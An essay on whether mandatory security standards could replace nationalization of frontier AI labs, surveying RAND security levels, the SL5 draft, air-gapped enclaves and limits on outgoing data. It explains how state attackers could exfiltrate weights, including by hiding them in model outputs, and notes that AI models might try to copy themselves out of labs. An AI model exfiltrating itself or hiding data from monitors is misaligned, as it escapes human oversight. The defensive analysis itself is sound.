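# Mandatory Security Standards for Frontier AI Labs as a Substitute for Nationalization

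## What is the choice between mandated security and state ownership?

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of its time. The leading American labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, are in the private sector, but their products have begun to matter to states. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from mid-2026, mentions reports that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Foreign intelligence services could use such a model for the same purpose, so they have good reason to want a copy.

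One response to the danger of theft is nationalization, in which the state takes ownership of a lab or its models, or absorbs the lab into a government project. Supporters argue that only a state can keep out another state's spies. Under a rival proposal, the labs would keep their present owners, but a mandatory security standard would legally require them to reach a stated level of protection, with verification and penalties. The state would vet staff, inspect facilities and help the labs detect and stop foreign spies.

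### What a lab holds that is worth stealing

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs become useful, and what the model can do depends on them. The research organization RAND (2024) focused on weights because they combine the results of a lab's spending on data, research and computing power in one place.

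Copying the file is enough because training a model is separate from running it and far harder to repeat. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and both date from 2023 and are now several generations old. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost under half a cent for roughly 750 words of text. The thief also needs to know the architecture, which is the arrangement of the network that the weights fit into, but might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

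A lab also cannot supervise a stolen copy of its model. Customers ordinarily reach a model through servers the lab controls, where the lab can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. A thief runs the copy elsewhere and can train it further for new purposes, and the lab cannot recall it. RAND, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral, counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

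Labs also hold algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for building better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), sorts these by the stage at which they apply. Some improve training itself, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others improve a model after its main training, usually at low cost, or make a finished model run faster and answer better. About every eight months from 2012 to 2023, such advances halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so a lab could get nearly three times as much out of the same chips each year.

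A stolen method is useless until someone with chips, data and engineers trains a model with it, but it can then improve every later model too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A spy who obtained this technique before publication would have had no model to run, but would have gained an advantage that compounded with each new generation of models. Methods are also harder to guard than model weights. Weights take up terabytes, so defenders can watch for a transfer of that size, while some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to be overheard in a phone call.

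Training data is less exclusive. Labs often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, as RAND noted, and a rival can do the same. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count the know-how of selecting and cleaning the data among the algorithmic secrets.

RAND grades the protection of weights on a scale from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which might plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets, drawing on 20 experts, and concluded that some measures at its top two levels might be out of reach without government involvement. This is expert judgement that nobody has tested on a working lab. If it is right, the state has to take part in any serious defence, and the dispute is over whether it can do so for a company it does not own.

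### The range of arrangements

Five arrangements run from leaving security to the labs to taking them over.

| Arrangement | Who owns the lab | Who decides how well to protect it | Who answers for a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promises | Private investors | The lab | The lab, to its investors and customers |
| Security as a condition of government contracts | Private investors | The agency that buys, for labs that choose to sell to it | The lab, which can lose its government business |
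| Mandatory standard for all frontier labs | Private investors | A regulator, under an act of Congress | The lab, to the regulator; the regulator, to Congress |
| Government-owned site with a contractor in charge | The state owns the site; the contractor remains a separate organization | The agency that owns the site | The contractor, under its contract; the agency, to Congress |
| Full state ownership | The state | The agency in charge | The agency and its political heads |

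American labs began with voluntary promises. Several have published frameworks that tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, but each lab writes its own and can rewrite it. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, also from RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) describe a firmer version in which an industry consortium certifies its members and can withdraw the certificate. Because joining would still be voluntary, they expected the consortium to keep its requirements lenient. State legislation has not moved the labs far from this position. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank survey that runs to June 2026, found that modest state bills modelled on industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed.

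Contracts give the government more leverage, since a buyer can set terms. Congress took this route in the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025 according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. The section requires the Department of Defense to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, and to weigh costs against benefits. The department must then add the framework to its procurement rules and its contractor certification programme, according to Crowell & Moring's law firm alert *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The framework covers physical security as well as cybersecurity. But it applies only to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, so a lab that finds the terms too strict can decline the work and carry on as before.

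Under the mandatory standard that Mitch and colleagues sketched, Congress would create a new institute inside the Commerce Department. Every developer of a high-risk model would have to register it and submit a security plan. The institute would inspect sites, conduct its own break-in tests and, as a last resort, suspend a company's operations. This is one of four designs they compared, and the only one whose stated requirements include protection against nation-states. The loosest relies mainly on self-regulation with voluntary help from the government. They rated the mandatory standard highest for security and likely compliance, but worst for the burden on industry. The ratings are informed guesses about how AI companies would behave, based on interviews and on seven American compliance regimes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care.

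The American nuclear weapons laboratories are contractor-run sites. The Department of Energy owns Los Alamos, for example, and an outside organization manages it under contract and employs the scientists. A frontier lab run this way might keep its managers and researchers while the state owned the data centre and the weights inside it. Under full state ownership, the company is no longer a separate party, and its researchers work for the government.

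Responsibility for a theft is harder to assign than it appears in the table. A regulated lab must provide a stated level of protection, but it doesn't have to guarantee that nothing will be stolen. If spies broke through defences that an inspector had approved, the lab could point to its compliance, and attention would turn to the regulator's choice of standard. At a contractor-run site, the agency and the contractor can blame each other. A government that owns the lab outright could only fine itself, so the pressure to improve has to come from Congress, the courts and the press.

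### Ownership and control

The first three arrangements give the government increasing control over the lab without changing who owns it. The usual term for this in the AI debate is "soft nationalization", which a 2024 analysis introduced. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had recently predicted that the US government would gather frontier research into a new Manhattan Project. The analysis argued in response that the government would treat a full takeover as a last resort, and that it could get most of what it wanted by adding rules, contracts and oversight as its concerns grew.

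The analysis listed thirteen groups of such policy levers. Several directly concern security: clearances for key researchers (government permission, after an investigation, to see classified information), mandatory physical and cyber protections, and outside audits. Others would place government liaisons inside a lab, like the resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, or require official approval before a large training run. Only one group involves the government owning shares in the company, from a minority stake of 10 to 25 per cent up to a full buyout.

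The analysis expected the government to use policy levers rather than seize the labs, because American policymakers would fear losing the country's lead if they removed competition among the labs. It also argued that a takeover would be a large undertaking, since companies such as Google and Microsoft were worth more than a trillion dollars each and had tied their frontier research closely to the rest of their business. Critics answered at the time that such obstacles would look small to a government that believed AI would decide the nation's future. That seems a fair objection, and the analysis itself allowed that a takeover could happen in the right circumstances. Another reader complained that the term covered a good deal of ordinary regulation, and the reply conceded that monitoring and oversight hardly fit it.

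A mandatory security standard is on the 2024 list, so someone who prefers it to state ownership still accepts a good deal of state control. For example, a researcher might go through the same background investigation under either arrangement.

A government can also own part of a company without controlling its security. Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026) reported in April that the US government had made itself the largest shareholder of the chipmaker Intel and of MP Materials, a rare-earths miner. Shares bring a claim on profits and perhaps some votes, but they do not by themselves give officials the authority over networks, buildings and staff that matters for stopping a theft. The term "soft" nationalization has become confusing because R Street, a think tank opposed to nationalization in any form, applies it to equity stakes and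 profit-sharing deals, a much narrower sense than the original. The Cairo Review avoids this confusion by asking who has custody of a model, who may release it, who controls access and who has the final decision, which makes formal seizure only the far end of a continuum.

### What "substitute" means

A government might nationalize a frontier AI lab to keep its models from foreign intelligence services. Mandatory security standards are a substitute for this purpose if, with the standards in force, state ownership would add too little protection to justify a takeover. State programmes also leak, so the standards should be compared with the security a state-owned lab would actually achieve, and they may be sufficient even if they fall short of perfect secrecy.

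Mandated security may also be only a partial substitute for state ownership. A mandate could protect weights about as well as the state could but protect algorithmic secrets less well, or it could eventually work well but too late. Even if it succeeded completely, a government might still have other reasons to nationalize a lab, such as wanting the public to share in its profits or wanting unrestricted military use of its models.

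### Why nationalization became a live question in 2026

The subject mostly interested specialists until early 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the company's refusal to let its model Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic and threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry. The blogger jhallard observed in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the labs, with their land, gas turbines and computing power, had come to resemble the heavy industry that the government has long directed in this way.

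Public ownership then gained support from very different people, most of whom were not thinking about espionage. On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares to a public fund. Three days later President Trump said that the government might take stakes in the same companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been pitching a government stake to officials well before Sanders or Trump spoke. By July Altman's proposed stake was 5 per cent, according to a Financial Times story relayed by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

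Alex Karp, head of the defence and data company Palantir, had spent six months warning other executives that "we're going to be nationalized". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that nationalization would speed up a fusion of corporate and government power. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "potential nationalization" in connection with artificial superintelligence, though The Cairo Review interprets this as contingency planning. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) thought nationalization had already begun through government stakes, procurement and national-security vetoes.

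In August, Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argued for taking over the two companies if investors turned away from them. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was uncomfortable with private companies building AI but preferred joint governance to government control alone (Bolt, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*). In November, the journalist Ackerman (2026) called for expropriating the AI companies in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, describing them as a dangerous enterprise that was working its way into the security state.

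## Why is foreign theft said to require a state takeover?

The argument that foreign spies make a state takeover necessary is older than the ownership proposals of 2026. Its best-known version appears in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024 about where AI was heading. The security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, described American labs as easy targets for Chinese intelligence. A later chapter, *The Project*, predicted a new Manhattan Project.

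The founders of Gladstone AI followed with a much more detailed study of what it would take to protect a national AI project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) drew on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals and lab researchers. The founders also recalled that a researcher at one lab had quietly urged them to recommend nationalization well before Aschenbrenner's essays appeared.

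The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If a foreign state steals a lab's weights or algorithmic secrets, the United States loses its lead in AI.
2. A private lab cannot stop a top intelligence service that is determined to steal them.
3. Only the state has the legal powers and the knowledge to stop such a service.
4. Therefore the state must run the project.

Aschenbrenner asserted all of this, though he was vague about what running the project would involve. Harris and Harris supplied much of the evidence but did not want the government to manage the research day to day.

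### What theft would cost

Aschenbrenner thought the theft of GPT-4 would do little harm. He was worried about future models that reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, and above all about a model that could do AI research itself. A lab could use many copies of such a model to build a better one, then repeat the process at increasing speed. If China copied the weights just as this began, it could start the same process at once, even if its own labs had been far behind.

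He also cared about the lead because American developers could use one or two years to pause and make a dangerous system safe, but would have to rush if they had only one or two months. He estimated that stealing algorithmic secrets could be worth as much to China as 10 to 100 times more computing power, while American export controls on AI chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold.

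Harris and Harris went further and said that the United States has no lead at all until it secures the labs. Chinese agencies spy freely on American companies, which American agencies may not do, so a breakthrough in San Francisco might strengthen the Chinese state before it reached the Pentagon. Some of their interviewees, including former officers of the National Security Agency (NSA), expected that by default China would wait until an American lab came close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It would then steal the model, sabotage the lab's remaining work and complete the superintelligence itself.

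The public cannot check much of this, because most of the witnesses are anonymous and Harris and Harris redacted many passages. Their account also suggests that theft would not wipe out the whole lead. They assume that China already knows every algorithmic secret the American labs have, yet they cite the chief executive of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, who said that chip export controls were the main thing holding his company back. If both are true, stealing the methods has not made up for the shortage of chips. They also accept that a country with more computing power could get better results from the same stolen model.

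Theft could still do enormous damage. Supporters of a security mandate can agree, because that damage is a reason to protect the labs whoever owns them.

### Why a private lab might fail

A private lab might be vulnerable to theft because it is unwilling to pay for better security, or because private effort could never be enough. There is evidence of unwillingness. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about one flaw that gave access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and another that would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. The researcher said both went unfixed for months after staff reported them. Another former OpenAI researcher guessed that executives expected "a slap on the wrist" at most for poor security. Harris and Harris also found that data centres had no common security standard and generally followed the terms in their customers' contracts.

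Aschenbrenner described the problem as a tragedy of the commons. A lab that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown for security falls behind its competitors, even though the country would be better off if every lab accepted it. This is a standard argument for regulation. A rule that binds every lab removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful, and a large enough fine gives executives a reason to comply. Harris and Harris themselves wrote that executive or legislative action would have to impose stricter and more consistent requirements on the companies that run AI data centres.

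There is less evidence for the claim that private effort could never be enough. Aschenbrenner pointed out that state hackers regularly break into Microsoft, a company with far more security experience than a start-up. He also reported a conversation with an unnamed "high-level security expert", who thought that even if a lab ran an all-out private security programme, China would probably still steal the weights of an AGI model if this were its top priority. Getting the probability down to single digits would take "more or less, a government project".

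This estimate has become central to the case for a takeover, but it is one person's judgement, reported second-hand, with no stated method or time period. The expert compared a private effort with a government project but said nothing about the option that matters most here, a private lab that the law compels to meet a high standard while the NSA tests its defences and counterintelligence officers watch for spies. The words "more or less" make it hard to tell whether such a lab would count as a government project.

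Aschenbrenner gave quantitative trading firms as an example of private companies that keep valuable secrets, even though an hour's conversation with a competitor could destroy a firm's advantage. He thought private companies could probably resist ordinary economic espionage too. However, trading firms don't have to withstand a foreign state that has made them its first target, so the example shows only that private ownership is compatible with secrecy.

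### What only the state can do

Aschenbrenner listed four things a government can bring: the authority to vet employees intensively, the threat of prison for leakers, physical protection for data centres, and the expertise of the NSA and the officials who run security clearances. He admitted that the government's own record was imperfect. Harris and Harris added that intelligence agencies know attack methods that labs and data-centre builders have never seen. For example, a spy can work out what a computer is doing from its electromagnetic emissions, and the standards for preventing this are classified.

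Their interviewees were most insistent about offensive counterintelligence, which means finding foreign spies and disrupting their operations before they reach the target. The special forces and intelligence veterans thought no defenses could hold without it. This is clearly work for a state. The claim that the labs need the state's powers and knowledge is probably the best-supported part of the argument, and RAND reached a more cautious version of it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) summarizes RAND as finding that stopping theft by motivated states may be impossible without government assistance.

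Vetting is a partial exception. Several national security professionals told Harris and Harris that the process for granting Top Secret clearances was too slow and overlooked useful information, including public records and commercial data. Harris and Harris therefore preferred background checks run by a private company and certified by the government, probably through an executive order that would also let labs hire and fire people based on the results.

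### From government help to government ownership

Aschenbrenner's wording shifts from government help to a government project. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he first says that adequate security "will only be possible with government help", then reports the expert's view that it needs something like a government project. In *The Project*, he says that a lab facing the full force of Chinese espionage would need "extensive cooperation" from American intelligence agencies, then writes in the next paragraph that "security alone is sufficient to necessitate the government project". He never explains why help and cooperation would be inadequate.

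The conclusion also depends on the premise that the state cannot use its powers on behalf of a lab it does not run. Neither work defends this premise, and some of their examples count against it. Aschenbrenner described the US government charging a Google engineer with stealing the company's AI code, so the threat of prison already applies to employees of private labs. Harris and Harris suggested staffing secure data centres with cleared contractors. Counterintelligence officers can also pursue a foreign spy whether the spy's target works for a company or the government.

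Aschenbrenner wrote that the government's AI project need not be "literal nationalization", and compared it to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs, the big cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture, which he called "unprecedentedly privatized" for something comparable to a weapon of mass destruction. Investors might keep their shares, but the labs would merge, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site to work on what would in effect be a national defence project. This would still be nationalization in the broad sense, because the government would have absorbed the labs' most important work.

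Hastings-Woodhouse described a legal route to a similar result. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and require companies to accept defence contracts. If the government used it to claim most of the computing power needed for frontier training, nobody outside the official project could build a frontier model, even though the companies remained private. She noted that lawyers dispute whether the act could go that far without Congress or the courts.

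Harris and Harris proposed something further from a takeover, a public-private partnership in which a department, probably Energy, would supervise the project and closely monitor security. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they consulted, including some inside the government, doubted that the government could run a frontier AI project day to day. They also said that the existing labs needed excellent protection even if the country never started a national project. In *Securing Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Edouard Harris said it was "not clear that it's the right decision" to launch one, but that somebody should think it through in advance. The host, Nathan Labenz, took their long list of vulnerabilities as a warning against trying.

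The two works contain some better reasons to think that a mandate might fall short, and one is speed. Aschenbrenner doubted that regulation could cope with a situation that changed every week. He was discussing the safety of AI systems, but the worry also applies to security, since a spy service can change its methods faster than an agency can rewrite a standard. A government in direct command could order a change the same day. A regulator with emergency powers might also do so, but the company's managers could resist or go to court.

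Another argument for a takeover is that a regulated lab still makes money by shipping products, so it will be tempted to do little beyond what the inspector checks. A government project would be under less commercial pressure, although its leaders would face political pressure to win the race. Labs might also need new data centres, which are expensive and slow to build. Harris and Harris reported that several teams were studying whether an existing data centre could be upgraded to resist the most capable states, and that the teams' preliminary answer was no. The government could order and help pay for new sites without owning the lab, but it would have to act early.

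Much of the case for a state takeover in *The Project* is unrelated to theft and needs a separate defence. Aschenbrenner also wanted an accountable chain of command over superintelligence, someone able to make hard safety decisions, and a government strong enough to stop dangerous AI from spreading to other states.

### A test with three probabilities

The disagreement becomes clearer with a little notation. Over some fixed period, let the chance that a foreign service steals the best American model be:

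- p(v) if security stays voluntary;
- p(m) under a mandatory standard with state support;
- p(s) under state ownership.

Advocates of a takeover usually point to the gap between today's labs and a government project, which is p(v) − p(s). That gap has two parts:

p(v) − p(s) = [p(v) − p(m)] + [p(m) − p(s)]

The first bracket is the protection a mandate would provide without a change of ownership. Only the second bracket, p(m) − p(s), is a security reason to take over the lab. If D is the harm from a theft and C is the extra cost of a takeover compared with a mandate, security justifies the takeover only when [p(m) − p(s)] × D exceeds C.

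The numbers below are invented to show how the test works. They are not estimates.

| Invented case | p(v) | p(m) | p(s) | Gap usually cited, p(v) − p(s) | Gain from ownership, p(m) − p(s) | Takeover justified if D exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mandate works well | 80% | 20% | 8% | 72 points | 12 points | 8.3 × C |
| The mandate works poorly | 80% | 50% | 8% | 72 points | 42 points | 2.4 × C |
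| The mandate works well and the state project leaks | 80% | 20% | 25% | 55 points | −5 points | Never, on security grounds |

In the top row, state ownership lowers the risk of theft by 72 percentage points compared with voluntary security. Someone who made only that comparison would favour a takeover if a theft did more than about 1.4 times as much harm as the takeover. Compared with a mandate, state ownership lowers the risk by 12 points, so a theft would have to do more than eight times as much harm as the takeover. People who expect theft to decide the fate of the world may still think that 12 points justify almost any harm from a takeover. But they need to show that the 12-point difference exists, and Aschenbrenner's expert does not help them do so. The expert's remarks suggest that the risk is above one half for an unaided private lab and below one tenth for a government project, but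 give no value for p(m), the risk under a mandate.

The number of labs also somewhat strengthens the case for a takeover, because a spy service needs to succeed only once. If four regulated labs held equally good models and their risks were independent, each would have to keep its own risk of theft down to about 5.4 per cent to hold the risk of at least one theft to 20 per cent. A single national project would give spies one target instead of four. However, the labs' risks are unlikely to be independent, since a method that defeats one lab may defeat the others, and a single project would put everything worth stealing in one place. A government could also limit how many sites may hold the most dangerous models without buying the companies, so the advantage comes from having fewer targets and only indirectly from state ownership.

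The three probabilities can also differ between weights and algorithmic secrets, and they will change over time. A takeover that eventually provided excellent protection could raise the risk at first if staff left or moved files in a hurry. A mandate that took four years to write would provide no protection in the meantime.

### Who makes the argument now

Officials have continued to talk of a new Manhattan Project, but usually with a focus on winning the AI race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, and in a 2025 speech Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) described both in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. She thought such nuclear comparisons were leading policy astray, though she shared the concern about a few company heads making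 decisions that could harm millions of people.

People who now want public ownership tend to give reasons unrelated to espionage. Ackerman called it "a sovereignty question" and wanted to use the Defense Production Act to take the companies from their owners without compensation. Lichtenberg reported that President Trump described government stakes as "a partnership in this revolution".

Many people who worry about theft have asked for less than state ownership. The think tank CNAS (2025) urged the government to work with the private sector to raise security requirements for labs and data centres. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argued that lab security is a national security responsibility and should not be left to private business decisions. They start from a position close to Aschenbrenner's, but want the president to secure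 the companies while leaving them private.

Adam Thierer gave a broader reply in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. He observed that every major technological revolution produces calls for central control or public ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs. This is a fair reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it does not show that a private lab can withstand the Chinese security services.

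### The forecast of a government project by 2028

Aschenbrenner presented his main claim as a prediction. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and "some form of government AGI project" to exist by 2027 or 2028. He thought discovering Chinese spies inside the labs was fairly likely to be a major trigger. In his detailed scenario, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily.

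By early December 2026 no such merger had taken place, and the labs were still private competitors that "secure and police themselves", according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). But the state had become much more involved than the public knew. VandeHei reported that the NSA was examining unreleased models and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them, which he compared to a secret regulatory regime. After Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told officials about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption, the administration asked them to pause that work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the results.

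All three companies paused, and the NSA was considering whether to require security clearances for such research and a first look at the findings, according to a Reuters report (relayed by Constantin, 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*). The agency denied that it was slowing the technology. It said in a statement that foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" the labs' "models, research, and people", and that it was working with the labs to defend them (quoted by Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*).

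Aschenbrenner's forecast has two years left, and its wording is loose enough that these arrangements might count as "some form" of project if they tighten further. The merged national effort he described in detail does not look close. So far, officials who feared that China would steal dangerous research have asked the labs to stop that research and have begun to consider clearances, but they have not taken over the companies.

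## What would stop a top intelligence service from stealing a model?

Aschenbrenner's expert thought that keeping the chance of theft below one in ten would take something close to a government project. Whether that is right depends on what the defences are and how many of them a company could build itself if the law required it.

RAND's five security levels are the usual starting point. Each level corresponds to the kind of attack a system should withstand. The levels come from a 2024 study that drew on about 30 interviews with specialists in government, the security industry and AI companies.

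| Level | Attack the system should stop | Who might carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, or skilled hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional attempts of moderate effort | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates or insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Intelligence agencies, in operations that the top states can run more than 100 times a year |
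| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The top agencies, in the handful of operations that matter most to them |

The same agency can therefore be an SL4 or an SL5 attacker, depending on how badly it wants the model. The definition of SL5 is also more cautious than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attacks at its level, while one could only "plausibly" claim that an SL5 system stops most of the attacks at its own.

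Higher levels need more layers of defence because states collect zero-days, which are software flaws the maker does not yet know about. An attacker with two zero-days might get through a couple of barriers, but one with 50 zero-days might get through nearly all of them. RAND therefore asked for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if it would hold even if every other layer failed.

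The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. There is no public record of such operations against AI labs that could settle the disagreement.

### The attacker in numbers

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned the highest security level into engineering requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre companies. Version 0.1, from March 2026, is a preliminary draft that covers only the measures that take years to prepare. A full standard would add many ordinary controls.

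The attacker in the draft is an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and can use infrastructure and secret access their state has built over decades. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the staff of such an organization as a mix of hackers, saboteurs, surveillance and logistics experts, and agents who recruit or deceive people.

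A billion dollars spread over four years and a thousand people comes to $250,000 per person per year, so salaries and running costs could use up most of it. The budget doesn't include tools and access inherited from earlier operations. RAND warned against judging a defence by how much it costs to break, because a state can use the same expensive tool many times. Even so, few states could afford many operations of this size. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for all its cyber operations in 2020.

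Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a lab that is close to automating its own AI research. They want to protect its weights, research and software from both theft and sabotage. They also count the AI models as possible insider threats, since a model might try to copy itself out of the lab. However, this version contains no measures designed specifically for that threat.

### A closed network with enclaves inside it

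The design starts with an air gap. The network on which a lab trains its most capable models and uses them internally has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. A hacker abroad then has no direct route in and needs an insider, doctored equipment or a harmful file that somebody brings across the gap.

The closed network can still join several buildings, including an office in a city such as San Francisco. Traffic between them passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies, so a flaw in one does not expose the data.

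This network contains smaller areas called weight enclaves. Each enclave holds the weights and only the machines that must read them directly to train the model, run it or study its internal workings. An enclave must fit inside a single facility, and no network cable may connect it directly to another enclave. A researcher elsewhere on the closed network can send the model a question and receive an answer, but cannot open the weights file. A spy who took over that researcher's computer would face the same restriction.

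Only approved code can run in an enclave. Reviewers test each program and sign it cryptographically, and the machines reject unsigned programs. This prevents an intruder from running their own software next to the weights. It also means researchers can't code interactively there, typing a command and seeing the result at once. Experiments, including those that AI models design and run, take place outside the enclave in confined environments with few privileges.

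Two people must approve important operations on the weights, at least one of them from the most closely vetted group, so bribing or threatening one employee is not enough. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop a top intelligence service. Solving this problem depends on what the government is willing to provide.

### How long it takes to copy a model

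The enclave's last defence is a limit on how fast data can leave. The lab enforces it in hardware, for example with equipment that physically cannot carry more than a certain number of bits per second. An intruder who gets past every other measure undetected still has to send a very large file over a very slow connection.

Take a model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, and suppose that each takes up one byte. A byte is eight bits, so the file contains 8 trillion bits. The time needed to copy it is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection:

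8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

That is the result for a fast connection of 10 gigabits per second. The table repeats the calculation for slower connections and smaller files.

| Limit on outgoing data | Whole file | Half the file size | One tenth of the file size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes | 80 seconds |
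| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 9 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 1.3 years | 93 days |

The smaller sizes matter because a thief may not need the whole file. Models still work fairly well when each parameter is rounded to four bits, which halves the size of this example. Many models also have partly separate components, and a fraction of these might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND advised defenders to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file. On that assumption, theft under a limit of 100 kilobits per second would take three months instead of two and a half years, and the lab would have to lower the limit to 10 kilobits per second to restore the longer period.

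A limit on outgoing data is useful even if it only delays the theft, because guards and monitoring systems have more time to detect it. A model that takes years to copy may also be out of date by the time the thief has all of it. But the limit has to apply to the total across all connections, since ten slow lines can carry as much data as one line that is ten times faster. It also doesn't protect the short algorithmic secrets that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe.

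Thiergart and colleagues leave each lab to choose a limit that suits its model and its expected attacker. At SL4, RAND suggested limiting outgoing data to about 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year. For the example model, this is 50 gigabytes a year, or an average of 13 kilobits per second. At SL5, RAND's limit for an isolated network was 50 gigabytes a month. Oddly, this is 12 times looser for a model of this size, and would let out the whole file in 20 months. The SL5 version also requires several people to review and approve anything that leaves, and each storage device they use must be far too small to hold the weights.

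The experts argued heatedly about such limits in 2024. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. Both sides may have been right about different kinds of work.

### What the limit does to ordinary use

Text takes up so little space that a connection of 100 kilobits per second can carry about 2,000 words per second, or 180 million words a day, at about six bytes per word. That is enough to give each employee of a 2,000-person lab 90,000 words of answers a day, more than anyone is likely to read.

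AI models working as researchers would use up the limit much sooner. If each copy of a model wrote 50 words per second, an invented but modest figure, 40 copies would fill the connection. A lab that automates its research would presumably want far more copies than that, so the limit would cause the most trouble in the situation Thiergart and colleagues designed it for. To stay within the limit, they suggest that the enclave could delete a model's long written reasoning and send out only the conclusion, or combine many results into one. The best model could also send out a short plan for an experiment, and weaker models outside the enclave could write the code. Any work that needs large amounts of data from inside the model would have to stay in the enclave.

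Serving the public is harder still. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, note that a commercial AI service often moves hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of its data centres, while a limit of 100 kilobits per second allows about one gigabyte a day out. The SL5 draft avoids this conflict by giving the public no access to its closed network. A lab could sell access to weaker models from ordinary data centres, but not to the protected model. Thiergart (2025), in the conference talk *Security*, had listed as an open question whether a lab could keep running a model for users at SL5 at all.

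Rinberg and colleagues propose a way to keep a large service open while making it less useful to a thief. Someone who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. A language model writes an answer in small pieces of text called tokens, using random numbers to choose among the likely ones. If the lab knows which random numbers the server should have used, a separate trusted machine can repeat the calculation and check whether the model would have chosen those tokens. Checking a finished answer is faster than writing it. Tiny differences between computers leave some doubt about each choice, so a thief can still hide data, but only by choosing tokens that the check can't rule out.

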